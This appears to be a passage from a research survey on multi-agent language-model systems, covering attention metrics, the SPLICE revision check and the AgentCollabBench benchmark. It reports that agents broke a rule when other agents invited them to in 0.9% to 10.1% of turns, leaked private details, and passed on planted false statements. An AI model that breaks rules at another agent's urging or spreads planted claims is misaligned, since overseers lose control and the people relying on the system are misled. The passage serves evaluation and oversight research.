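Liu and colleagues summarise the attention record as the average distance between each agent's total attention and 1. In the example with H, this average is 1.44 before the price update and 0 after it. They can compute it because their program sets the attention weights. In an ordinary system, the operator can count how many prompts contain each agent's messages, but this count does not show which messages the readers followed.

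When a receiver changes its answer, SPLICE compares the new text with the message and with what the receiver already had. When Gong and colleagues removed this comparison, the ToolBench score fell by 0.008, so it helped a little in deciding which revisions to keep.

AgentCollabBench contains 900 tasks from software development, system operations and data engineering, and can help developers compare models before deployment. Besides the tests with labels and false statements, it measures whether agents follow a rule when other agents invite them to break it, and whether private details leak into a later task. The four models broke the rule in 0.9% to 10.1% of their turns.

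The graph accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in how far labels travelled, depending on the model. But each task has a fixed graph, so the scores do not measure the effect of a link opening too late. An operator could test this by planting labels in different rounds on a changing graph and checking which agents have received them by the vote.
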